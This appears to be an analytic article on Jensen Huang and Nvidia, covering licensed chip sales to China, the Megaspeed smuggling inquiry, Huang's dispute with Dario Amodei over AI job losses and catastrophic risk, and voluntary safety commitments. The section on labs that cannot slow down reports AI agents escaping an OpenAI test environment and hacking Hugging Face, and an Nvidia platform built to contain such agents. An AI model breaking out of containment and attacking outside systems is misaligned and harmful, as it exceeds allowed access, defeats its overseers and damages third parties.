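Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on the list does not show that a company would give its chips to the army, but it makes the approvals hard to square with BIS's own condition that buyers keep military users out.

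BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", so they do not count deliveries. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in. Beijing later relaxed this, but Nvidia said in its accounts that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. Nvidia booked a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip for the first half of its fiscal year. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

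Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the price of about $27,000 a chip that Reuters had reported, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s, or about 15% of the number licensed. The estimate is rough, but even if the price were much lower, most of the licensed chips would still be undelivered.

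Huang wanted to keep Chinese developers on American technology, but that required Beijing's approval as well as a US licence. Beijing chose to protect its own chipmakers even when the US was willing to sell, which is awkward for his argument. Huang could reply that the US restrictions had made Beijing distrust American suppliers. That reply has some merit, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, long before the first AI chip controls.

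The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff at BIS to speed up H200 approvals. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December 2026 that Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for the sales early that year. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, then passed on the companies' edits and joined a call between US agencies at Kessler's request. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says these companies "helped write" the conditions. That may overstate their role, because the committee's summary does not say which edits BIS accepted. Regulators often consult the companies a rule will affect, but these conditions were meant to restrain the buyers who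 were proposing changes.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Licensed sales are only one way for Nvidia chips to reach China. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That June, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 deal, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

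Huang has since changed his position. Under oath on 1 December 2026, he told the House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement. On 3 December he told senators that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into computers.

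The most serious open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to a New York Times report of October 2025. The Justice Department is investigating whether restricted chips reached China through Megaspeed. In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. This doesn't rule out a customer diverting chips without Nvidia suspecting it. Huang also said Nvidia would cooperate with government inquiries.

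Teter testified that in October 2025 he ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, and that he told Huang "right away" and Huang accepted the decision. Huang had testified a day earlier that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). If Teter is right, Huang already knew when he met Trump in December 2025, days before the H200 announcement, that Nvidia had cut off a large customer under investigation.

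Mast told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's. Either Teter or Huang must be wrong about the timing, but people misremember year-old conversations, so the discrepancy does not show that either man lied.

The committee's summaries also describe a 2025 meeting at which Huang, two other Nvidia executives, a Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive with whom Huang had an affair, discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He asked BIS enforcement officials, who said it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. When the committee asked whether Huang had wanted this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one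 "must consider the possibility". Teter voiced this suspicion after Huang had repeatedly told the committee that compliance was Teter's responsibility.

Nvidia's safeguards looked weak in both men's testimony. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped those sales. Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also said Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that sell its products in Southeast Asia about some of its sales blocks. Nvidia has since expanded its use of Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to help detect smuggling, to cover more than 100,000 GPUs, though it has sold millions.

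Investigators have not publicly established that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China, or that anyone at Nvidia knew about diversion or helped with it. During the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be able to carry on if it found nothing important. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate committee on 17 December.

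### The turn of November 2026

US policy tightened within days of Huang's resignation. On 16 November BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. Earlier controls applied mainly to shipping chips, so a Chinese developer could legally rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not import. Data centres abroad now need a licence in certain cases to provide computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. BIS also added licence requirements for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

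John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the measures disrupted the global chip supply chain. The rule cuts Chinese developers off from much of the computing power they could still rent, as Amodei would want. But renting Nvidia chips had also kept them on CUDA, so the rule adds to the pressure that Huang warned would push them towards Huawei.

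The next day Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected no revenue from them that quarter. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also announced its new board committee that day, to oversee national security policy, export controls and global trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Two weeks later Huang was back in charge and still defending licensed sales to China before Congress.

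A future administration could reverse the BIS rule, so some members of Congress want to write stricter controls into law. In early December 2025, lawmakers were considering adding tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval, the Washington Sun reported. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.

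## What has Huang said about AI danger and job losses, and how well does it stand up?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Huang has argued against him ever since. Unemployment has not risen as Amodei feared, which favours Huang so far, though hiring for office jobs has weakened. Huang's dismissal of catastrophe is much weaker, because he puts the chance of it by 2030 at zero and has no better evidence for that number than his opponents have for theirs.

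### Who should build AI?

Huang first replied on 11 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (2025). He said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". He also claimed that Amodei thought AI was too expensive for anyone else to build and predicted that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang wanted companies to develop AI openly, not "in a dark room".

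Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

Amodei's statements up to that point support the denial. In the Axios interview he predicted the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, not of everyone's job, and suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, which Anthropic would also pay. Anthropic does argue that safety-focused companies should be among the leaders in AI, but that is very different from wanting to be the only one.

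At the end of July, Amodei himself responded on the Big Technology podcast to a stronger charge, that he wanted to "control the entire industry". He called it "an outrageous lie", according to The Decoder, and said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices. Nvidia then accused him, in a statement to Fortune (2025), of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture here means using rules to keep out competitors.

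That is a better criticism than the one Huang made in Paris. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't, so rules may protect Anthropic whatever Amodei intends. Huang has since moved towards this argument, telling Axios (2026) in July 2026 that some companies, which he didn't name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

### Tasks, jobs and radiologists

Huang bases his argument about jobs on the difference between a job's purpose and its tasks. According to the transcript in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he said in May 2026 that a radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose and treat patients, and that studying scans is only a task. He argued that if AI studies scans faster, hospitals can treat more patients, earn more and hire more staff. He expects the same in software, where he says companies have far more ideas than programmers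 to carry them out.

Whether this works depends on how much demand grows. The number of workers an industry needs is its output multiplied by the labour per unit. If AI cuts the labour per scan by a third, a hospital must do 50% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists. If it cuts it by 90%, the hospital must do ten times as many. Huang told the Milken audience he would concede that automation causes unemployment if people wanted no more work done than they do today, but he thinks people are too ambitious for that to happen.

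Huang likes the example of radiology because a famous forecast about it failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He later said he had spoken too broadly. The number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*. The US population grew by about 8% over the same period.

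Hinton was wrong about the job, but that doesn't show that AI created work for radiologists, as Huang claims. Half of that period came before Hinton's forecast. A second study projects growth of another 26% to 40% by 2055, depending on whether hospitals keep adding training posts. This suggests that the supply of doctors limits the profession's growth more than demand does. Huang mentions the long backlog of patients. Where a backlog exists, the time AI saves goes into clearing it, but a call centre that already answers every call has none to clear.

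Huang does expect some losses. In Paris he said some jobs would become obsolete, and at the Milken Institute he gave the example of restaurant staff who take bookings by phone. He also said graduates who are expert in AI will beat those who are not. That is probably true, but it is about who will get the jobs, not how many there will be.

### The labour market in 2026

Huang's best evidence comes from Amodei's own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, about as low as the Federal Reserve thinks it can sustainably go. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to workers whose tasks they don't. He also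 found no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handled every task.

McCrory was contradicting his chief executive, which makes him more believable than an economist at Nvidia would be. But he also found that hiring of young workers had slowed over the past year in the jobs most exposed to AI. Large technology companies also hire nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic, and employers cited AI for almost 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, according to the Miami Herald.

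The largest estimate of a shortfall came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. They found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause.

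This doesn't contradict McCrory, because a graduate who can't find an office job may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and so not count as unemployed. But it's hard to blame AI for the whole gap. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's launch, when AI could do little office work unaided. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

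Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was helping to eliminate a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most, down from an earlier estimate of about 16,000, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. At 11,000 a month, the loss is roughly 130,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of the workforce. One of the bank's economists expects AI to displace about 15 million people, or 9% of the workforce, over the next decade. Many of them would find other work, so this is not a forecast of 9% unemployment.

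These numbers are far from what Amodei described. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work than in June 2026. Even if AI had caused the entire white-collar gap and all 1.5 million people were now unemployed, the rate would be only about 0.9 points higher. But Amodei's five-year window runs until May 2030, and AI can do much more now than when he spoke. His tone has also varied. In May 2026 he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive, which is close to Huang's argument. A month later, according to Lichtenberg, he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

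Huang hasn't been proved right either. At the Milken Institute he said that building chip plants, computer plants and data centres in the United States had created hundreds of thousands of jobs, and that these would last four or five years. But such jobs could multiply while office jobs disappeared, so they wouldn't prove Amodei wrong. Huang also misstates Amodei's forecast. In July 2026 he told Axios it was "complete nonsense" that AI would destroy half of American jobs, but Amodei had spoken only of entry-level white-collar jobs, where the data look worst.

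### A zero chance of doom

Huang is even more dismissive of warnings that AI could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he complained of a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", TechRadar reported. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who warns that AI may cause a catastrophe. He said 90% of the messages about AI were pessimistic and scaring people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026).

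He has been inconsistent about his opponents' motives. On the January podcast he said the chief executives he was criticising were "advocating for themselves". In the spring he said people who warned of an AI apocalypse were trying to help but that their predictions would backfire (Ma, 2026). In August he advised AI companies that felt out of control to pace themselves (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He said the executives who warned of it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*).

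Days later the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He has a point, and Hinton largely agrees, having called such estimates a "wild guess" in August because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a probability. But the evidence is also too thin to support an estimate of zero. Huang also argues that doomers have a terrible record as forecasters, but he relies heavily on radiology, which is little evidence of whether people can control a very capable AI system.

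He has also argued that AI is not mysterious. At the Milken Institute, he said that it is software without consciousness and that engineers could not keep improving it if they did not know how to build it. But a system can do damage without being conscious, and people can improve things they don't fully understand, as farmers did when they bred better cattle for centuries before anyone knew about genes. Engineers know how to train a model, but training sets its parameters automatically, and researchers can explain only part of what the finished model does. Amodei made a similar point in 2025 when he called large language models fundamentally opaque.

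Huang's reassurance that plenty of people are working on safety is weaker still. In May he said that for every person trying to make AI smarter, ten were working to keep it safe and reliable. In September he told Klein that most AI companies put 80% of their effort into capability, whereas Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort checking its designs (Dina, 2026, *Don't ship the product*). He may have been counting different groups of people, but the second remark supports those who say safety work is lagging, although he expects the balance to flip.

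### When the labs say they can't slow down

Much of the interview with Klein concerned an incident in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang treated this as two engineering problems. He said testers must isolate agents properly, and developers must tell them which ways of reaching a goal are off limits. He also said companies should not ship products that aren't ready, but that rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which did their damage during testing. On testing, he said that if companies say they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

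Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies said that competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang denied that anyone was forcing the companies to release untested products. He was also suspicious of executives who wanted relief from antitrust and product liability law so that they could pace themselves. He is right to be wary of an exemption from product liability, which would remove a reason to be careful. But an antitrust exemption might make the industry safer, because antitrust law can stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together.

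He has also suggested that the industry uses fear to sell products. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that week and warned that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Coxon is probably sincere, since he gave up his job to issue the warning, but he may still be wrong.

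Eighteen days after the conference, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines AI agents to isolated environments and uses separate Nvidia chips to watch them and cut them off if they try to get out. Nvidia said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. Nvidia seems more likely to have found a way to make money from a real danger than to be exaggerating one to sell a product, though a cynic could use Huang's own reasoning to accuse it of exaggerating.

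Huang's other answer to AI misuse is open models. Asked at the Milken Institute about Claude Mythos Preview, he proposed defending computer systems with swarms of cheap open models that detect attacks and close security gaps. He argued that defenders could afford more of these models than any attacker. That may help, but an attacker needs only one gap and can download the same models. In his Senate statement of 3 December, Huang said open models help researchers examine and improve AI's safety. They do help research, but a company cannot take back an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

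### Both men have something to sell

The obvious objection to Huang's view is that he profits when companies build AI faster, since most of his fortune is Nvidia stock. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine techno-optimist. Others without his stake in chip sales hold a similar view of AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that society can learn from how it handled them, according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

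Critics say Amodei is self-interested too, because warnings that AI is immensely powerful advertise his product and strict rules could protect Anthropic's position. But he has proposed taxing his own industry, and frightening the public is an unlikely way to win customers. Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and supplies chips to both. We can't judge from their interests whether either man is right, but those interests are a good reason to give little weight to either man's word alone.

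### What Nvidia has agreed to

Huang wants governments to regulate uses of AI, such as medical scanners, and thinks a self-driving car should have to pass a test and get a licence. But at a G20 event in September he said governments should deal with "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". His own example conflicts with that rule, because a driving test is meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

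Nvidia's commitments to the government also conflict with it. On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House said Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

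Huang had already backed outside auditors in his interview with Klein, and Amodei has also called for independent safety evaluators. The accord also fits Huang's belief that the industry should take responsibility for safety, because companies joined it voluntarily. But auditors are useful mainly because they can find a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. Huang also says that a lab that cannot contain its experiments should be closed, and a voluntary accord gives no one the power to close it.
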